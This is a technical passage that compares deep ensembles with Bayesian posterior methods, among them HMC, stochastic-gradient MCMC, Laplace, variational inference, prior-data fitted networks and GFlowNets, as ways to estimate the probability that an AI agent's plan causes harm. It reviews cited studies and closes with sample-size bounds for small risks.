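The kernel K describes how the outputs of an untrained random network vary together, and the kernel Θ describes how a training step on one input changes the output at another. They are the same in the linear model, but in a wide network Θ equals K plus a term from the layers before the last one. The random starting function lacks the variance for this extra term, so the ensemble members start out too similar for training to turn them into samples from the posterior.

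For noise-free data and squared error, the mean of an ensemble of wide networks equals the posterior mean under a Gaussian process prior with kernel Θ, but the ensemble's variance is never larger than that posterior's and is generally smaller. As an invented example, suppose there is one recorded plan and one new plan. K gives each output a variance of 1 with no covariance between them, and Θ gives each a variance of 2 with a covariance of 1. After training on the recorded plan, an ordinary ensemble has a variance of 1.25 for the new plan, while the posterior variance is 1.5 with Θ as the prior kernel and 1 with K. Training more members estimates the 1.25 more accurately but does not bring it closer to either posterior variance.

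He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding an untrainable random function to each member before training:

δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · θ*

Here θ₀ is the member's starting weights, ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and θ* is a second random draw of weights with the last layer set to zero. As the width goes to infinity, each trained member becomes an exact sample from the posterior under Θ. The addition takes very little computation.

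He and colleagues tested this on 20 data points with networks of 512 units per layer, for which they could calculate the posterior exactly. The modified ensemble's spread matched the posterior's, while the ordinary ensemble's was too narrow. They also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and unfamiliar images. Among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensemble's error was over 15% lower than the ordinary ensemble's, but its error on the digits alone was about 0.2% higher. A similar test with colour photographs showed no clear difference. He and colleagues caution that nobody can say in general when the wider spread will help, since real models are always misspecified.

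### Why more members do not lead to the posterior

Networks of ordinary width are further from linear, and their loss has many separate minima. Fort and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, suggest that ensembles do well because their members reach different functional modes, meaning separate regions of weight space in which the networks behave differently. This would make an ensemble varied, but to match the posterior, the share of members in each region must also match that region's posterior probability.

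Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out the proportions. Each minimum has a basin, the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. If training continues for long enough, then

P(a member ends at minimum i) = P(a random start lies in basin i)

A posterior sampler follows a different rule, and there is no general reason for the two rules to agree. It draws from the region around a minimum with probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which is the region's total posterior weight (*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2017). A minimum has more evidence if it fits the data better, the prior favours it more, or the region of good fit is broader.

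Suppose the backup and hours rules are two such minima. The posterior favours backup by five to three, which gives an estimate of about 60% for the night-time deletion. If only one random start in ten leads to the backup rule, a large ensemble's estimate settles at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. This is below the company's threshold of 25%, so the plan goes ahead. Adding more members would reduce the random variation around 18% but would not move the estimate towards 60%.

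The theorem assumes that the minima are separate points, but in real networks they typically form continuous sets. Wild and colleagues say that the dependence on the starting distribution remains in that case, and conclude that a standard deep ensemble is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) had presented ensembles as an approximate Bayesian method, but only under explicit assumptions. The two positions are compatible, because an approximation can be useful even if it never converges to the posterior.

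An ordinary ensemble also lacks the posterior's spread around each minimum, since every member stops at the bottom. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how training with a constant step size can restore some of this spread by keeping the weights moving around the minimum. With suitable settings, the distribution of these weights approximates the posterior near that minimum. This does not correct the proportions of members at distant minima.

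In theory, random noise can correct the proportions too. Wild and colleagues add a penalty from the prior and random noise to every training step, which they call a deep Langevin ensemble. Its members converge to the posterior if training goes on forever. They compared it with an ordinary ensemble and a third method whose members also repel one another, on eight standard regression datasets. The ordinary and Langevin ensembles each had the best log score on three datasets, and the repelling ensemble had the best on two.

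They use a toy loss with 2,000 minima to explain why no method won. They started each method's 20 members from the same set of points. Under all three methods, the members fell into the same minima and stayed there, and 16 of the 20 were alone in theirs. So in practice, noise moves a member around inside its basin but hardly ever carries it to another. Twenty members are also too few to show whether a method samples the 2,000 minima in the right proportions.

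McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained three ensembles of 100 networks each to predict the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific up to 24 months ahead. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates improved up to about 10 to 20 members and then levelled off. This plateau means only that the ensemble is close to its own limit, which McAfee and Barnes say is not the posterior, citing Wild and colleagues and a 2021 paper by D'Angelo and Fortuin. They cite the same two papers for the finding that ensembles with convergence guarantees do no better than ordinary ones.

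They also point out that averaging has an advantage unrelated to Bayes' rule. The log score and other common scores are convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average loss of the members. The company would get this benefit from any collection of networks, however it trained them, so a good score is poor evidence that an ensemble resembles the posterior.

People still disagree about whether to call ensembles Bayesian. The title of *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes them as empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. In the extreme case, a prior chosen to make the data as probable as possible puts all its weight on the best-fitting networks, and Bayes' rule then leaves those weights unchanged. One could call an ensemble of best-fitting networks Bayesian in that sense, but that would not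 help the company, which wants a prior that people can read and correct before training.

### How often training finds each function

None of this shows how large the mismatch is in a real network. Skalse helped to measure it four years before the exchange with Greenblatt, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared a function's posterior probability with how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, arrives at that function. That frequency measures the size of the function's basin, so the comparison bears directly on the theorem of Wild and colleagues.

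In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images and stopping once it made no errors on them. They recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated each pattern of answers as one function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns, all compatible with the training data. The researchers trained the network a million times from random starts and also drew a million functions from the posterior.

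The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both. For these common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average function would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

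Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. They argue that the agreement arises because a network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, and this bias carries over to both the posterior and the functions that training produces. The choice of optimiser and its settings made smaller differences. These results are good evidence for Greenblatt's view that training several networks is much like drawing several posterior samples.

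How far it supports him on a harm screen is less certain, for several reasons. Mingard and colleagues did not sample the posterior of the network itself, but that of the Gaussian process it would approach if it were infinitely wide. They chose wide layers to keep the approximation good. (Infinite width is not always a safe guide. When they also simulated gradient descent in that limit, it missed functions that held about a third of SGD's probability.)

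The comparison also covers only functions common enough to appear in a million draws, and Mingard and colleagues say that a full comparison for improbable functions is not feasible. A tenfold discrepancy matters little when the company asks whether harm is more likely than not, but it matters a great deal if the company blocks any plan that is harmful under a hypothesis with 1% posterior probability, since training might find that hypothesis in only one run in a thousand.

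The experiment is also limited because it counts two networks as the same function if they give the same answers on the 100 test images, even if they would disagree on everything else. If the company ran this experiment on its old records, the backup rule and the hours rule would count as one function, because they agree on every record. The experiment could not detect that training nearly always chose the hours rule.

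### Ensembles against a long posterior run

Comparing an ensemble with the posterior of a real finite network requires a trustworthy sample from that posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced such samples for a 20-layer classifier of small colour photographs and a text classifier for film reviews. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an MCMC method that treats the current weights as a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior density. They ran it on 512 specialised chips, with up to 100,000 small steps between samples, and used the whole training set at every step.

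They first checked the HMC chains against each other, using a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains agree. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the photographs and 98% on the reviews. The statistic was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had not explored the same parts of weight space. The reference is therefore fairly reliable for predictions, which a screen relies on, but less reliable for the weights.

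Deep ensembles gave clearly different predictive distributions from HMC. Their distributions were about as close to HMC's as those from a standard MCMC method that saves compute by using a random part of the data at each step, and closer than those from variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. HMC predicted better than the ensembles on ordinary test data, though not on corrupted inputs. *Looking at the posterior* (2022) summarises the results similarly, saying that ensembles can misdescribe the true posterior but often describe it better than more advanced methods do.

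Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov, who both worked on the study, drew a stronger conclusion in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They accept that adding members does not make an ensemble converge to the posterior. But they reply that the same is true of variational inference and other methods that everyone calls Bayesian, and that even MCMC never gets near its theoretical limit on a large network. Some of these methods do worse than an ensemble in other respects. For instance, an ensemble's spread narrows as data accumulate, but Osband and colleagues proved that the distribution from dropout sampling, which randomly switches units off, stays the same if one duplicates the whole dataset.

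Wilson and Izmailov also question whether the members need to be posterior samples. The aim is to calculate an average over the posterior, and an engineer can usually use only 10 to 100 networks to do it. Random samples might include near-duplicates, so it is better to choose good networks from different regions, which training from separate starts tends to do. They illustrate this on a small regression problem, with 10 HMC chains of 500 samples each as the reference. Each additional network, up to 50, brought the ensemble's predictions noticeably closer to the reference. Additional samples from variational inference made hardly any difference, because they all came from one region.

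This is a convincing defence of ensembles against variational inference, but a weaker defence of giving every member the same weight. If each member represents a region, it should be weighted in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov answer that the trained networks have very similar losses and that the posterior has a very similar shape around each of them, so the weights should be nearly equal. That may often be true. But the backup and hours rules also fit equally well, and an ensemble would reproduce their five-to-three ratio only if training from random starts happened to produce the two rules in the same ratio as their prior probabilities.

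Skalse therefore conceded too much about the limit. A very large ordinary ensemble approaches a distribution that depends on the random starts and the training method, and this need not be the posterior. The two can be close on familiar inputs. The experiments give good reason to expect this for the most probable functions, but much less reason for an improbable hypothesis that predicts a disaster.

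### How to check a particular ensemble

The company can measure the difference itself, at least on a small version of its screen. One way is to repeat the HMC comparison. The engineer chooses a prior on the weights, trains the ensemble with the matching penalty, and runs several HMC chains from different starts on the same network and data. If the priors don't match, the engineer can't tell a difference in priors from an error in the approximation.

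For HMC, Izmailov and colleagues suggest that each move of the particle last πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior on a weight. The steps within a move must be short. When the researchers made them fifty times longer, the average probability of accepting a move fell from 72% to 12.5%.

The chains must agree with each other before they can serve as a reference. The engineer can then compare the ensemble's estimates with the chains' estimates and count the plans that one method would block and the other would pass. Comparing one chain with the pooled results of the others shows how much agreement to expect from a good approximation. The test set should include strange plans as well as routine ones, since the two methods may agree on all the routine plans and still differ on the strange ones, where the difference matters.

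The other method needs no HMC, because the engineer creates the truth. It has four steps:

1. Draw one set of weights from the prior and treat this network as the true one.
2. Use it to generate random outcomes for the plans in the company's records.
3. Train the ensemble on these made-up outcomes.
4. Compare the members' estimates for some new plans with the true network's chance of harm, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

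If the members are independent posterior samples, the true network has the same distribution as the trained ones, given the outcomes. With nine members, the true value is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it should be higher than all nine estimates in one repetition out of ten. If this happens more often, the ensemble underestimates the risk of bad surprises.

In the one-weight regression, the ordinary ensemble fails this test badly. All its members equal the posterior mean, so the truth is above every one of them half the time. An ensemble that leaves out one of the two kinds of randomness fails less badly, because its members are centred correctly but have half the right variance. If that ensemble is very large, its 90% interval contains the truth only about 76% of the time.

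An ensemble that ignored the records and returned fresh draws from the prior would pass the test, so passing doesn't prove that the approximation is good. The engineer should therefore also check the log score of the averaged predictions on further simulated outcomes, where such an ensemble would score worse than the posterior predictive. The ranking test also applies to each plan separately, so the engineer can run it on night-time deletions alone, where good results on routine plans can't mask a failure.

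## What a closer approximation costs

Skalse's first claim was that a Bayesian learner might approximate the posterior with far fewer resources than an ensemble would need. The company pays for training once, for storage as long as it keeps the screen, and for prediction every time the agent submits a plan. A method that reduces one of these costs may increase another.

### Keeping many networks

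A deep ensemble of M networks with P weights each takes M training runs, stores M × P numbers and runs M networks on every plan. Five networks therefore need five times as much training, storage and computation per plan as one.

Sampling methods also keep many networks but work harder to find them. HMC needs every record at each of its many small steps, while stochastic-gradient MCMC estimates the gradient from a small random batch. In its simplest form, each step is

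w ← w − (ε/2) ∇U(w) + √ε · ξ

where U is minus the log of prior times likelihood, ε is the step size and ξ is a fresh random draw with variance 1. The gradient pulls the weights towards a good fit, and the noise keeps them spread out. With 60,000 records and batches of 256, a step costs about 1/234 as much as one that uses all the data.

A smaller step size ε gives a closer approximation but requires more steps. In the earlier server-load example, the posterior for the single weight had mean 1 and variance 1/2. For that weight, the rule becomes w ← w − ε(w − 1) + √ε · ξ, and the variance of w settles at 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.2, the variance is 11% too large, and w takes 21 steps to lose 99% of its correlation with its starting point. With ε = 0.01, the error falls to 0.5%, but the same loss of correlation takes 459 steps. HMC avoids this error by rejecting some of its moves, but deciding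 whether to reject a move requires another pass over all the data.

A Bayesian deep ensemble starts one chain from each trained network, so the chains don't have to search for a region of good fit. If each of M chains keeps S samples, the company must store and run M × S networks. Once a chain is running, drawing another sample takes little compute, but each sample the engineer keeps adds to the compute needed for prediction.

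### Fitting one bell curve

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It puts a bell curve over the weights, centred on their trained values, and takes its width from the curvature of the loss. In the server-load example, the loss (w − 1)² + 1 has a second derivative of 2, and the inverse, 1/2, is exactly the posterior variance. For P weights, the curvature is a P × P matrix. With 76,000 weights, the matrix would have about 2.9 billion distinct entries, so engineers usually simplify it or calculate it for the last layer only.

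Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each weight during training. It usually treats the weights as independent, which limits storage to 2P numbers but can badly understate the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model outputs w₁ + w₂ for every recorded plan and w₁ − w₂ for a new kind of plan. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and one record measures the sum with a noise variance of 0.01. The record doesn't constrain the difference, so the posterior variance of the difference stays at its prior value of 2. The best approximation with independent weights gives each weight a variance of 1/101, so the difference gets a variance of about 0.02, about a hundredth of the true value.

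An ordinary ensemble does better here because training leaves the undetermined difference at its random starting value. If the starting weights come from the prior, the ensemble's variance for the new plan is 2, the correct value.

Predicting from a variational or Laplace posterior normally means drawing several sets of weights and running the network with each. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes a faster method, in which the network passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer. A weight with mean m and variance v, applied to a fixed input x, contributes a mean of mx and a variance of vx², so one pass can replace the repeated draws. On small ARM processors, this ran several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling from a variational posterior. The fastest method Klein evaluated, however, was an ensemble whose members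 share every layer except the last and are trained with a term that pushes their predictions apart.

| Method | Training | Numbers stored | Network passes per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, M networks | M ordinary runs | M × P | M |
| HMC, S samples | Many full-data steps per sample | S × P | S |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, S samples | Many small-batch steps per sample | S × P | S |
| Bayesian deep ensemble, M chains | M ordinary runs and M chains | M × S × P | M × S |
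| Laplace, all weights | One run and a curvature calculation | About P²/2 | S draws, or fewer with a formula |
| Variational, independent weights | One run with noisier gradients | 2P | S draws, or one analytic pass |
| Prior-data fitted network | One long run on simulated data | P, plus the records | 1, with the records as input |

### Eight thousand networks against one chain

The strongest evidence for Skalse's claim comes from Kobialka and colleagues, who compared Bayesian deep ensembles with much larger ordinary ones on two small public datasets. Ionosphere has 351 radar measurements for classification into two classes, and airfoil has 1,503 wind-tunnel measurements for predicting a noise level. Their sampler, a microcanonical Langevin method, moves the weights at a fixed speed and randomly nudges their direction as they move. In the configuration they describe, each chain runs for 50,000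 steps to tune the sampler and 10,000 more to draw samples, keeping every tenth sample.

The score is the log predictive density (LPPD), the average log probability of the held-out outcomes under the averaged prediction. The airfoil outcome is a continuous number, so its score uses probability density and can be above zero.

| Data | Method | Networks kept | LPPD (higher is better) | Accuracy or typical error |
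|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 8,000 ordinary networks | 8,000 | −0.292 | 91.5% correct |
| Ionosphere | 1 chain | 1,000 | −0.154 | 94.4% correct |
| Airfoil | 125 ordinary networks | 125 | 0.029 | RMSE 0.287 |
| Airfoil | 10 chains | 10,000 | 0.766 | RMSE 0.142 |

On the ionosphere dataset, a member with a chain took 8.25 times as long as an ordinary network, so the ensemble of 8,000 networks used nearly a thousand times as much computing time as the single chain, yet did worse. The scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities for the correct class of 86% from the single chain and 75% from the ensemble. On airfoil, a member with a chain took 12.22 times as long, so training ten chains took about as much computing time as training 125 networks. The ten chains gave the observed outcomes about twice the density and halved the typical error.

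The factor of a thousand needs careful interpretation, though, because the scores of ordinary ensembles usually level off within tens of members. Adding thousands more takes more compute but hardly changes the score, so almost any ratio is possible. The more informative result is that one chain beat an ensemble that had almost certainly levelled off. If that holds in general, the company could not match the chain's score with ordinary networks, however many it trained.

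The relative amounts of computation are different at prediction time. For each plan, the company must run 80 times as many networks with the ten airfoil chains as with the ensemble of 125. Even the single ionosphere chain requires a thousand passes, whereas an ordinary ensemble of 20 needs only 20 and would probably score close to the ensemble of 8,000. The comparison doesn't show how much of the chain's advantage would remain if the engineer kept only 20 of its samples, which is what a company with a busy agent would most want to know.

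It is also unclear whether both methods targeted the same posterior. For the sampler, Kobialka and colleagues use a Gaussian prior on the weights throughout. They describe training the ordinary networks with a penalty that shrinks the weights and stopping each one early based on its validation score. They report neither the width of the prior nor the noise model for this comparison. The noise model matters for LPPD because a network that learns how noisy each measurement is can score much better than one that assumes the same noise everywhere. In a separate benchmark on airfoil, where the networks predicted only a mean, the chains averaged 0.016 and ten ordinary networks −0.293. The set-up can evidently change the score about as much as the choice of method does.

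The chains also continued training on the data long after the ordinary networks had stopped. A useful control would train each ordinary network for the same number of extra steps, without the added noise, and average a thousand snapshots taken along the way. The halved error on airfoil makes this control more important, because the same pattern would appear if the ordinary networks were undertrained.

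Both problems are tiny. Kobialka and colleagues normally hold back 20% of a table for testing, which is about 70 rows for ionosphere, so the difference in accuracy there amounts to about two rows. Their standard network for tables has around 700 weights, while a screen that reads plans would probably be a language model with billions of weights. They also measured predictions rather than distance from a trusted posterior, so the result supports a slightly different claim from Skalse's, though arguably the one the company cares about more.

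### Larger networks and cheaper approximations

The advantage was much smaller on images. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, Kobialka and colleagues trained ten networks with 76,106 weights each and continued each with stochastic-gradient MCMC. LPPD rose from −0.534 to −0.515, equivalent to about 2% more probability on the correct answer, and accuracy rose from 82.2% to 82.7%. Training took only about a quarter longer, but each chain kept 100 samples, so the Bayesian version had to run 1,000 networks instead of the ensemble's ten. On a set of clothing images, a thousand chains reached 87.15% accuracy, compared with 87.06% for a thousand ordinary networks.

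These experiments used a different sampler from the one used on the tables, so the shrinking gain may not be due to size alone. Kobialka and colleagues give reasons to expect sampling to become easier as networks grow. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and a chain can get stuck where all the units are off because the gradient vanishes there. In a one-input network with M hidden units and symmetrically distributed weights, the probability that all the units are off is 2⁻ᴹ, or a quarter for two units and one in 65,536 for sixteen. They also ran up to 10,000 chains on some problems and found that the score rose quickly over the first 10 to 20 chains and slowly after that. The compressed samples from one such experiment took up about 100 gigabytes, so storage remains a burden at that scale.

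Bayesian methods that take less compute than sampling often did worse than ordinary ensembles. On each of four tabular regression datasets, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks had a higher LPPD than both a last-layer Laplace approximation and a variational one, and the sampled networks had the highest. On CIFAR-10, the variational method took longer than the ten-network ensemble and classified only 71% of the images correctly.

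Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, found much the same in chemistry. Their networks replace a computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculation by predicting the energy of an arrangement of atoms. They compared five-network ensembles with two variational methods on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, once with nearly all the training data and once with a fifth of it. One variational method treated the weights as independent, and the other, called radial, let them vary together. The table gives the mean absolute error in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom and the average negative log score. Lower is better for both.

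| Method | Error, full data | Log loss, full data | Error, one fifth | Log loss, one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 6 | −4.2 | 35 | −3.3 |
| Variational, independent weights | 21 | −2.9 | 54 | −0.5 |
| Variational, radial | 21 | −2.2 | 77 | 58 |

The ensemble also took less computation to run, using five passes per prediction, compared with twenty draws from each variational posterior. But the method with independent weights made fewer very large errors on the small training set, and the variational methods were competitive or better at predicting energies in a more varied set of small organic molecules. The radial method had the lowest calibration error on titanium dioxide, meaning its intervals contained the truth about as often as they should.

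That last result shows that judging a screen by calibration alone can be misleading. With a fifth of the data, the radial method had a lower calibration error than the ensemble (0.05 against 0.20), but its log loss was 58. Farris and colleagues attribute the high log loss to a few predictions that were far off but had very small stated uncertainty. In a harm screen, a prediction like that could let a harmful plan pass with a confident estimate of no harm.

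Farris and colleagues did not test MCMC, which they considered too computationally demanding for networks of this kind, so their results agree with those of Kobialka and colleagues. Skalse's claim does not hold for the variational methods here, but it has support for sampling, at least on small problems where the company has enough compute to run all the samples.

### Paying in advance

Amortised inference does most of its computation in a single training run. Prior-data fitted networks, which learn from simulated datasets, are the best-measured example. Hülskamp and colleagues chose a prior simple enough for MCMC to provide a reference. Each dataset drawn from it has four input features, and a random network with two small hidden layers determines the labels. They trained the prior-data fitted network on up to 3.2 million of these datasets. For each of 512 test datasets, they ran 24 MCMC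 chains of 60,000 steps, including warm-up, and pooled the results.

With anywhere from 4 to 4,096 records, the fitted network's predictions scored nearly as well on average as the reference. The remaining gap, the amortisation error, was very uneven. With at least 1,024 records, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of it. With 4,096 records, the network was 5.5 times as far from the pooled reference as a single chain, and for more than a third of the inputs its estimate lay outside the range spanned by the 24 chains, although its average calibration was still almost perfect. The gap also widened when the researchers multiplied the input values by up to three, which made them improbable under the prior but left the correct posterior predictions well defined.

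In regression tasks with little noise and thousands of records, the reference's 24 pooled chains were too spread out, because every chain got the same weight however well it fitted. The fitted network predicted better on these tasks.

Hülskamp and colleagues then asked what an ensemble of fitted networks adds. For any group of networks,

average error = error of the averaged prediction + gain from averaging

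where error means the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior predictive. For example, suppose the correct estimate for the night-time deletion is 58%, and two fitted networks give 40% and 60%. Their average error is 0.033. The averaged prediction, 50%, has an error of 0.013, so averaging removes 0.020. It can't remove an error that both networks share.

On 30 real classification datasets, ensembles of eight fitted networks (four at the largest size) improved the log score by 1.7% to 3.1% over their average member. Stochastic-gradient MCMC started from those members added at most another 0.42%. More simulated data steadily improved each network, but the networks still did not fully agree. A harm screen has to deal with cases that are rare under the prior. The researchers suspect that the networks still differ on such cases, which have little influence on training because they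 are rare.

The gain persisted in a model with 27.5 million weights. Eight separately trained copies combined beat their average member on all 38 classification datasets in one benchmark, and four copies achieved about 85% of that gain. Training the eight took about 1,386 GPU hours, roughly three times the estimate for the official single model, and each prediction needs eight times the computation. The official model still had a slightly higher rating, but the difference was within the margin of error.

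This approach combines Greenblatt's ensemble with Skalse's Bayesian learner. Each fitted network approximates a posterior over explanations of the company's records, and the ensemble averages out some of the error in that approximation. The chains added little, perhaps because the training data were almost unlimited, so few settings of the weights were nearly as good as the best. The ionosphere example had very many such settings because it had only a few hundred rows of data.

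### Generative flow networks

A prior-data fitted network returns a prediction but no hypotheses, so it can't directly support Bengio's search for one plausible hypothesis that predicts harm. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) produces hypotheses. It builds each one in steps, for instance by choosing the next symbol of a theory, and learns step probabilities so that it generates each finished hypothesis with probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

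When only one sequence of steps leads to each hypothesis, training aims for the condition

Z × (product of the step probabilities) = P(D | h) P(h)

where Z is a learned number that should end up equal to the sum of the right-hand side over all hypotheses. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. (If several sequences lead to the same hypothesis, the condition needs an extra factor to divide its weight among them.)

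In the maintenance example, prior times likelihood is 0.405 for the backup hypothesis, 0.243 for hours and 0.032 for chance, so Z should be their sum, 0.68. If the first step chooses between a rule and pure chance, and the second chooses which rule, the correct probability of choosing a rule is 0.648/0.68, or about 95%. The correct probability of then choosing backup is 0.405/0.648, or 62.5%. The product of these two probabilities is 0.596, the posterior weight of the backup hypothesis.

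Each training step computes the likelihood of a complete hypothesis by checking it against the records. After training, the network can generate a new hypothesis without a random walk. The company must still run every sampled hypothesis on each plan, so the computation needed for prediction grows with the number of samples, as it does with the number of members in an ensemble.

The main risk is that training never tries an important hypothesis. If the GFlowNet generates only the hours and chance hypotheses, it can satisfy the condition for both with Z = 0.275 and probabilities of 88% and 12%. Its loss on everything it generates is then zero, but its estimate for the night-time deletion is 11%, so the plan passes the screen. Longer training would not correct this without deliberate exploration, such as the second generator that Bengio proposes. Ensembles can also miss a hypothesis, but each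 new random start gives another chance of finding it.

### Being Bayesian about a small part

Even five full copies of a language model may be too expensive to train or run, so engineers usually keep the large model fixed and apply Bayesian methods only to a small part they add to it.

The smallest such part is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal representation of a plan by a list of weights and turns the result into a probability. With 4,096 weights, the full covariance matrix has only about 17 million entries. After the large model processes the plan once, the company can run a thousand sampled probes with about four million multiplications, less than a thousandth of what a model with seven billion weights needs to process a single token.

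In a forum discussion of Bengio's programme, Greenblatt argued that Bayesian inference is probably feasible over a small head on top of an existing network, such as a linear probe or a two-layer network. He expected this to capture almost all the advantages of Bayesian inference over the whole network, but cited no experiment. He also thought people seldom use Bayesian methods because ensembles probably work well enough.

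His prediction depends on what the large model represents. If its representation of a plan records the deletion and the time of day but not whether a backup exists, every possible head gives the same output for two plans that differ only in their backups. No posterior over heads can then include the backup hypothesis. An ensemble of heads has the same limitation, so this counts against small heads in general and does not favour either side of the dispute.

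Low-rank adapters act deeper in the model. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, the engineer trains 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. An ensemble of adapters, or a Bayesian posterior over them, therefore needs little storage. But adapters change the calculation inside the model, so each ensemble member or posterior sample generally needs its own pass through most of the model.

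Laplace-LoRA, which Adam Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one adapter normally and then fits a bell curve around it, using a simplified curvature matrix. BLoB, from 2024, learns the means and variances during training and limits the extra computation by making only the matrix A random. Later methods reduce that computation further. ScalaBL (2025) confines the randomness to a few numbers per adapter, and Training-Free Bayesianization adds as much noise to a finished adapter as it can without hurting performance too much on a set of check questions.

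The Laplace-LoRA and BLoB papers report better calibration than ensembles of a few adapters on multiple-choice questions. This is some evidence that a posterior over a small part of the network can be better calibrated than a small ensemble, with less training. It is weaker evidence that either method closely approximates the posterior, because both fit a bell curve around a single solution, and good calibration can hide large errors on a few inputs.

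The only direct report on Greenblatt's simplest proposal, a Bayesian linear probe, is a forum comment written from memory. The commenter recalled that Adam Gleave tried one as a DeepMind intern in the summer of 2021, on the company's large language model Gopher or Chinchilla. In the commenter's recollection, it did not improve on ensembling for the tasks Gleave considered. The comment includes no figures and does not describe the ensemble.

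That missing description matters because a linear probe trained with the usual penalty on its weights has only one best setting. If training runs to completion, every probe in a plain ensemble reaches that setting and the ensemble has no spread, as in the server-load example. Any variety in Gleave's ensemble must have come from something else, such as different subsets of the data or larger trainable parts. The company could repeat the experiment with little computation by fitting the Bayesian probe and an ensemble of randomised probes to the same representations, then comparing their estimates on plans that resemble none of the old records.

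## Estimating a small probability of harm

A 25% threshold is far too high for a disaster. Suppose the agent plans to delete some old encryption keys that no program has used for a year, which would save the company $50,000. But if the archived backups still depend on the keys, the deletion would make every backup unreadable and cost $100 million. The plan is worth the risk only if the probability of harm is below 50,000/100,000,000, or 0.05%.

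Suppose also, for simplicity, that hypotheses with a total posterior mass of 0.002 give this disaster a probability of 1, and that all the others give any harm a probability of 0. The posterior predictive probability of harm is then 0.2%, four times the limit, so the screen should block the plan. But a screen that holds only a sample of the hypotheses may contain none that predict harm.

### How many samples it takes

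One independent posterior sample misses these hypotheses with probability 0.998. Ten samples all miss them with probability 0.998¹⁰, or 0.98. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company needs

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,500

samples. Estimating the mass with a typical error of 10% takes about 50,000. Ten samples could not give the right answer even by luck, because their average is either zero or at least 10%.

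A Bayesian learner that only draws samples needs as many samples as an ensemble needs members, even if each sample takes less computation. An explicit posterior reduces that number only if the learner can use it for something other than sampling.

Greenblatt suspects that a single network already behaves somewhat like an ensemble, so posterior samples would differ little. If so, each network might output about 0.2% for this plan by itself, and a few networks would be enough. But to check whether plans that the screen rates at 0.2% do harm at that rate rather than at 0.05%, the company would need thousands of recorded outcomes, because even at 0.2% only one plan in 500 does harm.

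### What it means when no member predicts harm

The same calculation also works in reverse. If the harm-predicting hypotheses have mass m, then N independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − m)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on m with 95% confidence:

m ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If 100 samples all miss the probability mass on harm, the upper limit on that mass is about 0.03, because they would all miss a larger mass less than 5% of the time.

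In the forum discussion of Bengio's programme, Greenblatt said that an ensemble of N members can rule out probabilities down to about 1/N, citing Hoeffding's inequality. Under the usual form of this inequality, the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting this bound to 0.05 with N = 100 gives t = 0.12, four times the binomial limit. The bound is loose here because it allows for values that vary widely, while a yes-or-no quantity that is nearly always "no" varies little. Greenblatt's 1/N is right to within a factor of about three, but it comes from the binomial calculation.

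| Samples, none predicting harm | Chance of missing a mass of 0.002 | Binomial limit on the mass | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 82% | 0.030 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.0030 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | about 2 in a billion | 0.00030 | 0.012 |

Five samples, the default size of a deep ensemble, are too few to establish that the probability of harm is below 25%. The binomial limit also applies when members output small probabilities instead of zeros. If each of 100 samples gives a probability of harm of 1% or less, the posterior predictive probability of harm is at most about 4%.

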